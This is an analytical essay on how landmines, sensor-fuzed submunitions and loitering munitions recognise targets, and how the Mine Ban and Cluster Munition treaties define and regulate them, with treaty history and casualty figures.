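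The Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Its parties promise never to use these mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years. They must also clear mined areas within ten years, though they can ask for more time, and fence those areas until they have cleared them. The ban applies however long a mine lasts, even if it would reliably destroy itself after a day.

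The convention defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to incapacitate, injure or kill. This includes mines triggered by soldiers as well as civilians. The preamble cites the principle of distinction, but the ban would apply even to a mine whose sensor could tell soldiers from civilians perfectly.

The 1996 protocol has nearly the same definition, except that it covers mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006), a table of governments' statements on the subject, includes Norway's account of how the word "primarily" was dropped. Some countries at Oslo wanted identical definitions in the two treaties. Others, with strong support, wanted to leave the word out so that the ban would also cover mines meant mainly for vehicles but that functioned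 as anti-personnel mines.

The negotiators also agreed that an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device. Campaigners for the ban called this exception the treaty's major weakness. To narrow it, Norway proposed that it cover only devices that respond to an attempt to tamper with the mine "or otherwise intentionally disturb" it. Human Rights Watch reports that Norway and others stressed the word "intentionally". In their view, an anti-vehicle mine would count as an anti-personnel mine if an innocent act could set off its anti-handling device.

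The exception does not cover an anti-vehicle mine with a tripwire or a tilt rod, because these parts are the mine's ordinary trigger rather than protection against tampering. Whether the convention bans such a mine therefore depends on the word "designed".

### What a mine is "designed" to do

One group of states takes "designed" to refer to the maker's purpose, so a mine built to stop tanks is not an anti-personnel mine, even if a person sometimes sets it off. The other group takes it to refer to what the fuze does. These two readings correspond to Moyes's two overlapping circles, which are the things a mine's maker wants to hit and the things that match the mine's target profile.

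The ICRC table lists 22 states that thought the convention covered anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuzes, and six that disagreed or did not want to discuss the question under the convention. The ICRC had itself argued for the broader reading, but it quotes the governments' own statements, which show that the division was less clear than the count. Croatia, one of the 22, had only offered to discuss tilt rods. Japan and Sweden, two of the six, mainly preferred to work on the problem in the CCW.

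Canada's forces regarded anti-tank mines with tilt rods as banned anti-personnel mines because a person could detonate them inadvertently. Canada also thought that no pressure-activated anti-vehicle mine should fire at less than 150 kg. France disagreed with this approach, holding that judging a weapon by its effects rather than its design "runs counter to the provisions of international law".

An anti-tank mine with a tilt rod can kill a person who brushes against the rod while crossing a field on foot. The convention does not cover this mine if the maker's purpose is decisive, because the mine was made to destroy tanks. It would be illegal under a test based on the fuze, since a walker's light push can set it off. The ICRC considered it absurd to exempt such a mine, because the convention would then prohibit killing a person with a small charge but permit killing the same person with a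 much larger one. New Zealand worried that a state could keep very sensitive mines simply by claiming that it had designed them for vehicles.

Under its version of the purpose reading, Britain agreed that the convention bans a mine if exploding at a person is "any part of the design purpose", and that nobody may rename an anti-personnel mine an anti-tank mine. This covers a maker who secretly wants to hit people but not one who is indifferent to them, and indifference seems the likelier explanation for most tilt rods. Norway's history of the word "primarily" does not settle the matter, because it shows that a secondary purpose is enough, which Britain accepted, but not that purpose is irrelevant.

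Under the other reading, in which "designed to" means "capable of", the convention would ban many mines with pressure fuzes. A mine that fires at 180 kg will not explode under a walking man, but the Loughborough measurements suggest that it can under a running one. Britain objected that this reading could cover all munitions that a person might set off in some rare circumstance. The Czech Republic argued similarly that a person could activate any anti-vehicle mine.

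The ICRC avoids this result by requiring more than the possibility that a person could set off the mine. In 2003 it told the treaty's members that if a person can "easily" detonate a mine, that is a result of its design, whatever its label. Its *Views and Recommendations on Improvised Explosive Devices* (2019) uses "design" to refer to the weapon's normal functioning. This works well for the tilt rod, which functions normally when anything pushes it. It is less clear whether a pressure mine is functioning normally when a man sprinting across its plate sets it off. States would need to agree on a threshold to apply the test to pressure fuzes, and they had already failed to do so.

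Soldiers can also change a mine's fuze after it leaves the factory. The TMRP-6, an anti-vehicle mine that Slovenia and Croatia both held, can fire by pressure or by tilt rod. Slovenia's defence ministry pointed out that the manual describes pressure as the main method and the rod as an exception for when soldiers expect tanks. Croatia accepted that a person could certainly set off the version with the rod. On the purpose reading, the mine has the same legal status in both forms, while on the other reading it becomes an anti-personnel mine when a soldier fits the rod. The second reading focuses on the part that endangers people, and removing that part is often enough.

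Several states did roughly that without settling what the word meant. In 2001 Sweden prohibited its soldiers from taking two types of mine out of storage without removing the tripwires. Slovakia decided to destroy nearly 9,000 mines with tilt rods, and Hungary withdrew 400,000 from service. Britain defended the purpose reading but called tilt rods, tripwires and breakwires unacceptable ways to detonate anti-tank mines. The legal dispute therefore probably matters most for pressure fuzes, on which states had no comparable shared practice.

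The ICRC tried to turn this practice into a compromise. In February 2003 it proposed that the convention's members agree on best practices for fuzes without giving up their legal positions. It consulted many governments and offered to hold another expert meeting. It gave up that May in a statement, *Approaches, including best practices, to reduce the humanitarian impact of mines* (2003), because it had found no willingness to settle the issue this way under the convention. This left the CCW as the remaining hope for common rules.

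### Why the talks on anti-vehicle mines failed

States were already discussing anti-vehicle mines in the CCW. In December 2000 the United States, with support from several members of the Mine Ban Convention, had submitted a draft protocol that would have required the mines to be detectable and limited how long some of them stayed live. States did not reach consensus on it a year later, so they set up a group of experts, which discussed the subject until 2006.

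The humanitarian case for new rules rested more on blocked roads than on how fuzes worked. The ICRC counted 20 incidents in the 1990s in which the Red Cross and Red Crescent encountered anti-vehicle mines, and reported 16 of their staff killed and 63 injured. In Bosnia in 1993, a mine forced back a convoy of 14 lorries bound for two towns where people were reportedly eating poisonous mushrooms to survive. Even a suspected mine could make relief much more expensive, because delivery by air can cost 10 to 20 times as much as delivery by road. In Mozambique, local people avoided a stretch of road between two district capitals for ten years, although the demining organisation HALO Trust found only one mine when it cleared the road.

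Direct casualties were harder to establish. From news reports and its own records, the ICRC found 12 incidents over 14 months in which about 100 civilians died and 140 were injured, or 20 casualties per incident. That average is probably too high, because newspapers tend to report incidents with many casualties and miss smaller ones. A later project by GICHD and SIPRI, which gathered reports more systematically, recorded 137 incidents in the first nine months of 2015, with 232 people killed and 259 injured. This was fewer than four casualties per incident, and 54 per cent of the casualties were civilians. The total was still likely to be too low, because many reports do not identify the type of mine.

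Armed forces had reasons to resist new rules on anti-vehicle mines. These mines can stop or redirect tanks, and they cover ground that an army cannot cover by other means. They are also cheap, and more sophisticated mechanisms raise their price. At the 2015 meeting that GICHD reported on, critics of new rules suspected an attempt to weaken certain states' armed forces. They blamed the harm on irresponsible use by armed groups and by states outside the amended protocol, and they doubted that technical fixes would work, since these could also fail.

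Some of this is persuasive. A poor country with a long border and few tanks may have no affordable substitute for mines, and armed groups often leave no record of where they laid theirs. But bad record-keeping is also a reason to make mines easier to find, since a mine that deminers can detect remains detectable after an armed group steals it.

Detectability was one of the two issues on which the talks broke down. Plastic mines contain so little metal that ordinary detectors may miss them. The military case for keeping them is weaker than the case for mines in general. Brigadier William Sowry, then head of Australia's defence staff in London, told the 2015 meeting that armies usually prefer to break through a minefield quickly with machines, so undetectable mines have limited military value. Detectability makes a large difference to deminers. HALO Trust estimated that Somaliland could have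 been free of mines by 2012, saving about $30 million, if the mines on its roads had been metal-cased.

The other issue was how long mines should stay active. A minefield meant to protect a border for years loses its value if the mines switch off after a month, but a farmer needs them off before the ploughing season. The proposals dealt with this partly through marked and monitored areas, but Article 36 points out that they allowed some mines outside such areas. It also notes that the talks gave little attention to whether a fuze could distinguish a civilian vehicle from a military one.

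In November 2006 the CCW's members again failed to reach consensus, and the draft protocol lapsed. A group of states declared they would follow its main practices as national policy. Another attempt in 2012 ended without agreement on what to do next. At the 2015 meeting, the United States still supported the draft. It said it used only detectable mines and had fitted all its anti-vehicle mines with self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

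The choice of forum contributed to this outcome. France, Germany, Japan and Britain had all argued in 2001 that anti-vehicle mines belonged in the CCW. Their argument was a good one because the CCW included major military powers that had stayed out of the ban, but working through the CCW also meant that all of them had to agree.

### The ban under pressure

Five countries on Russia's borders have since left the Mine Ban Convention, citing the security situation in their region. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be parties on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. In late 2025, Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 parties. Since then these five have left and Lebanon has joined, which leaves 162, the total in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story on the monitor's latest report.

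In July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation. The convention has no provision for suspension, and Landmine Monitor considers the move unlawful. A state may withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. This rule prevents states from leaving when they most want the weapon, but it may also encourage states that fear an invasion to leave early, as Russia's neighbours did.

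The United States moved closer to the ban in June 2022, when it decided not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. But it agreed to supply some to Ukraine in November 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth revoked the 2022 limits.

Russia never joined the convention and has used mines widely in Ukraine. In March 2022 Ukrainian deminers in the Kharkiv region found the POM-3, a Russian mine whose seismic sensor detects approaching footsteps. The experts in Geneva had wanted such sensors on anti-vehicle mines to ignore people. The POM-3 is an anti-personnel mine on either reading of "designed", but its sensor cannot distinguish a soldier's footsteps from a civilian's.

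Casualties from mines and other leftover explosives have been rising. UN News' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports 6,279 for 2024, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 for 2025, the highest annual total since 2020. About 84 per cent of them were civilians, according to ABC News. These totals include unexploded ordnance, so they cannot show how much of the harm came from mines, let alone from a particular kind of fuze.

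Casualties can also rise without anybody laying new mines. Syria had 1,602 casualties in 2025, an increase of more than 50 per cent, largely because civilians were returning home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. Myanmar, where both sides in the civil war use mines, had the most casualties that year, with 1,891.

The five states that left the convention are still parties to the amended CCW protocol. They can lawfully lay anti-personnel mines again if they fence and guard them, or if the mines meet the 30-day and 120-day limits.

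## Sensor-fuzed submunitions and the test written for them in 2008

Governments have regulated sensor-fuzed submunitions, which search for a target for only a few seconds, very differently from mines. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) recounts how 107 governments met in Dublin and, on 30 May 2008, adopted a treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small explosive charges over an area. Some of those governments owned or wanted munitions whose submunitions carry sensors, and the treaty leaves such a weapon outside the ban if it meets five conditions. One is that each submunition must be designed to detect a target, but none specifies how well it must distinguish a tank from a tractor.

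### How a submunition finds a target

Armies wanted sensor-fuzed submunitions for destroying tanks when they knew the general area but not the exact positions. Older cluster munitions do this by covering the whole area with explosions. A sensor-fuzed submunition is supposed to fire once, at one vehicle, or not at all. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) compares five types, partly from manufacturers' material, and all five operate in much the same sequence.

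A gun or an aircraft delivers a carrier, which opens above the target area and releases the submunitions. Each one spins as it comes down, so its sensors sweep the ground. If an object matches the target profile, the warhead fires a metal slug down at its top, where a tank's armour is usually thinnest. If nothing matches, the submunition should destroy itself. As a back-up, many types have a short-lived battery, so a submunition that reaches the ground intact soon loses the power to fire.

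The German SMArt 155 artillery shell carries two submunitions that descend on parachutes. Their sensors measure heat and use radar that both sends out signals and picks up the radiation objects naturally emit. The search area is about 35,000 square metres.

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, made by the US company Textron, is a 427 kg aircraft bomb. The US Air Force calls it the CBU-97, or the CBU-105 when it has a guidance kit. It releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four small submunitions called Skeets. These 40 warheads spread over the target area, and each searches its own patch of ground with heat and laser sensors. A Skeet that finds no match should destroy itself within about eight seconds of launch.

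The manufacturer's description of BONUS, a Swedish-French shell similar to SMArt 155, gives some idea of what a profile contains. The second version uses a laser to measure the shape of whatever is below. It treats an object as a non-target if it is too high, too low or too wide, or if its heat falls outside the profile. The experts in Geneva had wanted this kind of double check for mines. It should rule out a house or a campfire, but whether it also rules out a delivery van with a warm engine depends on how narrowly the engineers set the limits.

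Jenzen-Jones, citing a 2009 GICHD guide, reports that newer submunitions are better at telling military vehicles from civilian ones, but that older types still in service have only a limited ability to do so. He gives no error rate for either group. A US memo of 2002 put the price of one SMArt 155 shell at $50,000 to $60,000, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to make the target profile narrow enough to avoid wasting shells on vans. But some users may want a wider profile that includes unarmoured vehicles.

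The latest Russian submunitions can work with an identification system that recognises friendly forces. This protects the army's own vehicles but not civilian ones, which lack the equipment, so the system would not distinguish them from enemy vehicles.

### The five conditions

The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) defines a cluster munition broadly, as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kg each. The parties promise never to use, produce, stockpile or transfer one. Article 2(2)(c) excludes munitions that, "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions", have all five of the characteristics it lists. The table sets the treaty's wording beside Jenzen-Jones's assessments of the two main weapons.

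| Wording of the condition | What it measures | Sensor Fuzed Weapon | SMArt 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Each munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions" | Number of warheads in one carrier | Fails, with 40 | Meets, with 2 |
| "Each explosive submunition weighs more than four kilograms" | Size | Fails, at about 3.4 kg | Meets, at about 6 to 7 kg |
| "Each explosive submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object" | Whether the design includes a detection function aimed at one object | Meets | Meets |
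| "Each explosive submunition is equipped with an electronic self-destruction mechanism" | Presence of a device | Meets | Meets |
| "Each explosive submunition is equipped with an electronic self-deactivating feature" | Presence of a part that runs out | Meets | Meets |

The limit on the number of submunitions provides real protection against a faulty target profile, which can lead a single SMArt 155 shell to strike at most two wrong objects, compared with 40 for the American bomb. But the limit applies to each munition rather than to the whole attack, and an artillery battery can fire as many shells as it has.

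Weight is a proxy here too. The condition excludes most of the simple bomblets that older cluster munitions scatter by the hundred, because they weigh far less than 4 kg. A heavier submunition has room for good sensors but may not contain them.

The last two conditions concern how long a submunition stays dangerous. They require each submunition to have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature, which the treaty defines much as the 1996 mine protocol does. Unlike the protocol, the treaty sets no maximum failure rate for either.

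The detection condition is the only one that concerns the classifier, and it is very easy to meet. It refers to what the submunition "is designed to" do, so a submunition whose sensor often makes mistakes can still satisfy it. It requires the target to be a single object but not a military one, so a submunition built to find and strike one farm tractor would comply. The word "single" does not limit the damage to one object either. The Skeet's warhead also throws smaller fragments, meant for people and unarmoured vehicles near the main target. Jenzen-Jones still counts it as meeting the condition, but notes that one Skeet may hit several things.

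All five weapons in Jenzen-Jones's comparison meet the detection requirement, including SADARM, an American artillery shell whose early versions had more trouble with bad weather and cluttered backgrounds. The legal weapons differ from the banned ones in the number of submunitions and the weight of each. An aircraft bomb carrying fifteen of Russia's SPBE-D submunitions is a cluster munition, but by Jenzen-Jones's reckoning a rocket carrying five of them is not, although the sensor and target profile are identical. This assumes that the SPBE-D deactivates itself, which Jenzen-Jones could not confirm. A single American canister with four Skeets would become legal if each Skeet weighed 0.6 kg more.

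The treaty's criteria also do not include how accurately the carrier arrives. Jenzen-Jones considers the CBU-105 the most precisely delivered of the five, yet the treaty bans it and allows the unguided SMArt 155. Russia and the United States have not joined the treaty, so it does not bind them.

### Could the test require more than it seems to?

A stricter reading might start from the opening words about "indiscriminate area effects". If a submunition fires at any vehicle it finds in an area the size of five football pitches, one could argue that the attack strikes the area indiscriminately, even though each shot hits a single object. The campaign's representatives made a related argument at the time, according to *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They argued that a weapon could meet every technical condition and still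 be banned if it had the effects that the opening words describe.

The drafting history gives this reading little support. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who led the work on the definition, explained in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Ninth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) that delegates had measured each proposed condition, alone and in combination, against the need for accuracy and reliability, because the treaty was meant to deal with inaccurate and unreliable cluster munitions. An accurate weapon in this sense concentrates its force on one object instead of spreading it over an area, and a reliable one explodes when it should. A submunition that fires its slug through the roof of a bus and leaves no unexploded remnant would therefore count as both accurate and reliable.

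Negotiators also reworded the detection condition, moving it away from the question of what else might be near the target. MacKay's draft referred to a submunition "designed to locate and engage a point target within a pre-defined area". The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) reports that three days after MacKay presented the draft, Morocco called "point target" too vague, and Spain asked for a definition of "pre-defined area" so that states could not use the weapons indiscriminately against non-military targets. To address these objections, the negotiators changed "point target" to "a single target object" and dropped the reference to an area.

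Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) makes the phrase slightly clearer, as "a target that is a single object", but still does not specify what kind of object.

So the plain reading seems right. The treaty limits the number, size and active life of submunitions and requires a detection function, but it sets no standard for how well that function distinguishes military from civilian objects. An exempted weapon can still be used unlawfully, because the rule of distinction, which the treaty's preamble restates, applies to an attack with SMArt 155 as it does to any other attack. But a commander can learn very little about what will trigger a shell from the fact that it passed the 2008 test.

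### The case for the exclusion

Several armed forces saw sensor-fuzed munitions as a replacement for the weapons they were about to lose. UNIDIR describes an internal French review, apparently finished early in 2008, which concluded that most of France's cluster munitions were of limited use and that BONUS could at least partly replace them. During the conference France withdrew its M26 rockets, which made up more than 80 per cent of its stock. The exclusion thus became part of a bargain in which governments gave up large arsenals of area weapons but kept a small number of expensive sensor-fuzed weapons.

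Germany stated the principle most directly in the debate of 26 May, saying the exemption was meant to ban munitions for area targets and allow those for point targets. Norway had helped start the process but did not think every weapon with submunitions should be banned. It wanted to judge weapons by their effects, and believed certain sensor-fuzed munitions did not have the effects that made cluster munitions so harmful.

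Australia also warned that an overly broad ban might push armies towards substitutes that were worse for civilians, since the targets would remain after the weapons were abolished. The US Department of Defense made a similar argument from outside the negotiations in 2008, predicting that heavy use of ordinary single-warhead weapons could in some cases cause unacceptable damage.

This argument has some support from Iraq. Two US artillery officers who used SADARM there in 2003, quoted by Jenzen-Jones, wrote that commanders asked for it instead of massed artillery to destroy stationary vehicles. Two submunitions with a mediocre classifier may well be safer for people living nearby than dozens of shells fired at the same field. They look less favourable compared with a guided weapon that a person has aimed at one identified tank, or with no attack at all.

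Norway also proposed the weight condition, an idea from Ove Dullum, a Norwegian defence scientist who wanted a simple rule that would close loopholes. France supported it partly because an upper weight limit would protect a French runway-attack weapon. The ICRC could accept a minimum weight because it thought that a limit on number alone might lead states to compensate by other means, and that a minimum weight would help to "future-proof" the treaty.

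### The case against it

Many delegations, including Mexico, Costa Rica, Honduras and Burkina Faso, supported deleting the exclusion in Article 2(2)(c). Iraq, attending as an observer, agreed, arguing that no weapon is completely accurate or reliable. Jamaica was not convinced that any cluster munition caused "acceptable" harm.

Others objected to the conditions themselves. Spain called the limit on number arbitrary. Slovakia doubted that electronic safeguards alone would make a munition reliable. Rae McGrath, a campaigner who wrote a paper on SMArt 155 the following year, called the limits on both number and weight arbitrary, arguing that neither could be shown to prevent indiscriminate area effects or reduce the danger from unexploded submunitions. Spain had a stake in the outcome, since it had its own cluster munition with electronic safeguards and tried until late in the conference to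 save it. But the criticism is partly fair, because the danger to civilians does not change sharply at ten submunitions or four kilograms. The best defence of the limits is that they were easy to check and together banned nearly all the cluster munitions that had harmed civilians.

Venezuela went further and said there was no evidence that having all the listed characteristics would keep a munition from being indiscriminate. Laos, where people were still living with American bomblets from the Vietnam War era, wanted more specific evidence that exempted weapons would not cause unacceptable harm. The Democratic Republic of Congo also asked for proof.

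The two sides disagreed about who had the burden of proof. UNIDIR quotes MacKay as saying, shortly before the conference, that in the talks on exclusions he would press those who opposed any exclusion to name the humanitarian problems that a weapon with the proposed characteristics had caused or would cause. This was hard to answer because hardly anyone had used such weapons.

A combat record could make a large difference, as it did for the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism. Britain and others had argued that the mechanism made it acceptable. Borrie recounts that the case for exempting it collapsed after Norwegian researchers and an independent bomb-disposal expert produced evidence of duds by combining test data with surveys in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the M85 extensively in 2006. Delegates had no equivalent study of how well sensor-fuzed submunitions recognised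 their targets, and nobody in the recorded debate of 26 May asked for one. The exemption for sensor-fuzed submunitions survived partly because their most likely fault, misidentifying targets, had left no comparable evidence.

Austria suggested dealing with this uncertainty by having states report on new weapons and their effects. It disliked abstract criteria for future weapons whose effects nobody knew. Malta supported the reporting requirement, and the ICRC recommended a commitment to review the accuracy of exempted weapons. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference adopted a definition that contains neither measure.

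The Cluster Munition Coalition, the main campaign group, also officially preferred deletion, but its negotiators decided that simply repeating this would leave them without influence. Richard Moyes, their lead on definitions, who later wrote *Target Profiles*, argued that the defining feature of a cluster munition is that it distributes explosive force across an area. This argument worked well against the M85 and similar weapons, but it also gave grounds for excluding SMArt 155 from the definition, because SMArt 155 does not distribute force across an area.

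Some campaigners were angry when they learned how much their negotiators seemed to have accepted under a banner that promised no exceptions and no loopholes. The negotiators were delighted because the text would outlaw practically every weapon with submunitions that the participating states had in service. Judged by the harm documented by 2008, they had good reason to be, though the question of what a sensor would mistake for a tank was still mostly in the future.

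The American weapon fell under the ban because it carried 40 light Skeets. Textron had sent representatives to brief diplomats, researchers and campaigners, arguing that the weapon attacked point targets and had several safeguards against leaving live duds. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster munitions*, part of an online course, says the aim was to exclude from the ban sensor-fuzed munitions that had few submunitions, higher reliability and infrared sensors for targeting vehicles. The final text requires a small number of submunitions but does not set a level for reliability or mention vehicles.

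### Duds

A submunition that fails to explode can kill someone long after the attack. Older types killed at least 25 US military personnel in the 1991 Gulf War, according to US government figures cited by Jenzen-Jones. These deaths are one reason armies themselves wanted better safeguards.

A US law passed in 2007 prohibited exports of cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded, and in 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates planned to hold US forces to a similar limit from January 2019. A weapon could meet that standard and still fire at civilian vehicles, because a submunition that fires at the wrong vehicle counts as having worked.

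Test results for particular weapons are patchy. The US Army stopped buying SADARM in fiscal year 2000, largely because it was expensive and its submunitions were unreliable. SMArt 155 reportedly worked well in tests under various environmental conditions, but Jenzen-Jones gives no success rate. Jenzen-Jones also warns that the dud rates some manufacturers claim from tests may not hold on the battlefield.

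In April 2003, during the advance on Kirkuk in northern Iraq, a US air controller called in 16 CBU-105 bombs against Iraqi armour, guns, support vehicles and troops spread along a four-kilometre ridge. In Textron's promotional material, the controller praised the weapon for "having a zero dud rate". Sixteen bombs carry 640 Skeet warheads, so even a 1 per cent failure rate would have left about six duds on the ridge, which soldiers passing through could have missed.

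Jenzen-Jones says that evidence from real use clearly contradicts the claim of a zero rate. Part of that evidence is a Skeet that Human Rights Watch documented near al-Amar, Yemen, in 2015. Because it could still be found and photographed, it had presumably neither fired at a target nor destroyed itself. This shows that the safeguards can fail, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often. People have also photographed a SADARM submunition that failed in Iraq in 2003 and a Russian SPBE that failed in Syria in 2015.

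Sensor-fuzed submunitions are still not as bad as ordinary bomblets. Bomb-disposal experts who had handled unexploded Skeets told Jenzen-Jones that they were "orders of magnitude safer" than other types. The governments that wanted the exclusion therefore appear to have been broadly right about duds, even if the manufacturers oversold the technology.

### Firing at the wrong object

Iraq also provides the clearest combat figures for a weapon that meets all five conditions. US artillery fired 108 SADARM shells there in 2003 and credited them with destroying 48 vehicles. Each shell carries two submunitions, so 216 were fired, or four and a half for every vehicle destroyed. The others may have found nothing that matched, missed, failed, or hit a vehicle already struck by another submunition. Some may have fired at something that was not a military vehicle. The published total doesn't show how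 often each of these happened or what the 48 vehicles were.

Kirkuk provides even less evidence on this point. The controller said that the CBU-105s had destroyed more of the enemy than 16 ordinary bombs could have, but the account does not give the number of targets. A defended ridge during a battle is also an easy setting for a classifier, because most of the vehicles there belong to the enemy.

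SMArt 155 and BONUS had not been used in combat when Jenzen-Jones wrote in October 2021. Ukrainian forces have fired both since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, mostly against an army with many armoured vehicles. Film of a burning tank shows only that the weapon can hit its intended target, not how the same sensor would have responded to a lorry on the next road.

Jenzen-Jones gives no rate of firing at the wrong object for any of the five types, either in tests or in combat. Such a rate would be harder to establish than a dud rate. Deminers can count the duds left on the ground and compare them with the number of submunitions fired, but a submunition that fires at a civilian lorry destroys itself and leaves a wreck. An investigator may be able to tell which weapon hit the lorry, but not whether the lorry matched the target profile, was hit by fragments meant for a neighbouring vehicle,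 or had soldiers in the back an hour earlier.

Jenzen-Jones asks whether a submunition that finds no target fires its warhead in the normal way when it self-destructs, and what happens if the warhead is then pointing outside the target area. If it does fire normally, a submunition that correctly found no target could still send a slug of metal into whatever is in front of it.

Recognition errors are much easier to measure on a test range than in combat. Testers could put vans, buses and tractors with warm engines among the tanks and publish how often the submunitions fired at each type of vehicle. The treaty does not require anyone to do so.

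## Loitering munitions: from radar signatures to learned images

A sensor-fuzed submunition has a few seconds to find a target, while a loitering munition can search for hours.

Sari compares how two Israeli weapons recognise targets. Harpy, a loitering munition, identifies radars from their transmissions. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, checks camera images against representations of targets that its software has learned from data. Sari argues that Harpy matches objects to its target category more closely, because the signal it detects is what puts an object in that category, while the bomb's camera detects only features that objects in its target category tend to have.

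### How Harpy finds a radar

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) built Harpy to destroy the radars that guide air-defence missiles. Before launch, its crew programs a search area. Harpy flies there, circles, and compares each radar emission it detects with a stored library of signatures from hostile air-defence systems. If an emission matches, Harpy dives onto the source and explodes. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, Harpy breaks off the attack automatically.

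Sari takes these details partly from a group that monitors autonomous weapons. The maker's current brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), calls the weapon "fully autonomous" but mentions neither the library nor the automatic abort.

Harpy's crew does not need to know where the radar is, or even that there is one. The American company Palladyne AI advertises this as an advantage in *HARPY*. A pilot normally fires an ordinary anti-radiation missile at a radar already picked out, and the missile has only a short flight in which to find it. Harpy can search for two and a half hours, according to one journalist whom Sari cites.

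People still decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, which signatures belong in the library and how close a match must be. Harpy applies those general decisions to a particular emission. It strikes as soon as it confirms the match, so it does not have to track one object among others for long.

### Defining features and proxy features

In the bus example, height stood in for age. If the company instead let everyone under 1.4 metres ride free, height would be a defining feature, because the line on the door frame would mark the exact limit set by the rule. A correct reading of the line would then always show who rides free, though a driver could still misread it.

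Harpy comes close to this second rule. A radar has to emit to work, so the emission is part of what makes it useful to an air-defence battery. A tank's appearance is less closely tied to its function, since repainting the tank doesn't affect how well its gun works.

The emission also shows that the radar is still working, so Harpy is unlikely to strike one that has already been destroyed. But Harpy also spares radars that it could lawfully destroy, since a military radar does not become a civilian object when its crew temporarily switches it off. The automatic abort therefore has more to do with the sensor's limits than with legal protection.

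Sari calls the defining feature "the hostile emission", but the seeker can use a signature to identify only the type of radar transmitting, not who is operating it. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both entered their war with Soviet-designed air-defence radars. The emission is therefore a defining feature of a working radar of a certain type, but only a proxy for an enemy radar. The crew has to choose signatures and a search area that single out the enemy's radars.

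### A civil radar and a radar beside a hospital

Suppose a civil aviation authority takes over an old air-defence radar to guide airliners, and the armed forces make no further use of it. Its signature is still in Harpy's library, so Harpy would attack it.

Military radars are normally military objectives by nature, but this one no longer contributes to the fighting, so it is a civilian object. Striking it would be a classification error, even though the seeker measured the signal correctly and matched it to the right radar model in the library.

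The answer changes if the same radar also sends its data to an air-defence battery. It then contributes to military action, and destroying it would probably bring a definite advantage. Harpy would have classified it correctly. The danger to airliners that lose their guidance becomes a question of incidental harm, meaning harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target. The ICRC includes reasonably foreseeable indirect effects in that harm. This radar's emissions may be identical to those of the purely civil one, because the difference lies in where the data go.

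A military radar beside a hospital raises only the second kind of question. The radar is a lawful target and Harpy has identified it correctly, but the expected harm to patients and staff may still be excessive. A better signature library would not help, because the hospital emits nothing that Harpy is designed to detect. The commander has to consider the hospital before launch, along with every other place in the search area where a radar might be. This is harder with mobile radars, which can move next to a hospital while Harpy is in the air.

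A smaller warhead and a more accurate strike can reduce this kind of harm, but they do not protect a radar that should not have been a target. In May 2011 a British aircraft destroyed a coastal radar station at Brega in Libya with one small missile and left an adjacent building standing, according to the Washington research institute CSIS.

### How the SPICE-250 recognises a target

The SPICE-250 glide bomb carries a 75 kg warhead up to 100 kilometres. Its maker, the Israeli company Rafael, announced in June 2019 that it had tested automatic target recognition on the bomb.

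Bombs in the SPICE family already used scene matching to find fixed targets. According to Janes, the bomb compares the live picture from its camera with reference data stored for that mission. The match shows whether the bomb has reached the right place. Target recognition instead checks whether an object is of the right type, so it is useful against vehicles that have moved.

The C4ISRNET article *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019) describes how Rafael's software combines three-dimensional models of the target, uploaded to the bomb, with deep learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit many examples. The bomb can then distinguish a convoy it is meant to attack from other vehicles that it has "learned" to ignore.

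Engineers set limits for height, width and heat in the BONUS shell, so a reviewer could check whether a delivery van falls within them. A learned profile may contain no such limits. Training favours whatever visual features separate targets from the other examples, even if those features are unrelated to an object's military role. Sari concludes that the bomb's reliability depends on how closely the learned features correspond to the legally relevant ones.

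Gideon Weiss, a marketing executive at Rafael, told C4ISRNET that the more representative the data are of the target, the more robust recognition will be in real life. He added that software updates have to keep pace with an enemy that conceals its vehicles or changes their appearance. Radar libraries also need updating when new radars come into service, but a tarpaulin can change how a vehicle looks.

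Representative data can make the software better at telling one type of vehicle from another, but they help less with inferring a vehicle's legal status from its type. That inference is very uncertain for a pick-up truck, as it is for the requisitioned lorry, but fairly reliable for a self-propelled gun, because such guns are military objectives by nature and few civilians own anything similar.

A camera also has an advantage over a radar receiver because it can show a medical emblem, a crowd or the building next door. The SPICE-250 can send video back over a two-way link, and Weiss said an operator can abort the attack or choose a new target until a few seconds before impact. Harpy's tighter match comes from a sensor that detects much less of the scene and would give a supervisor much less to judge.

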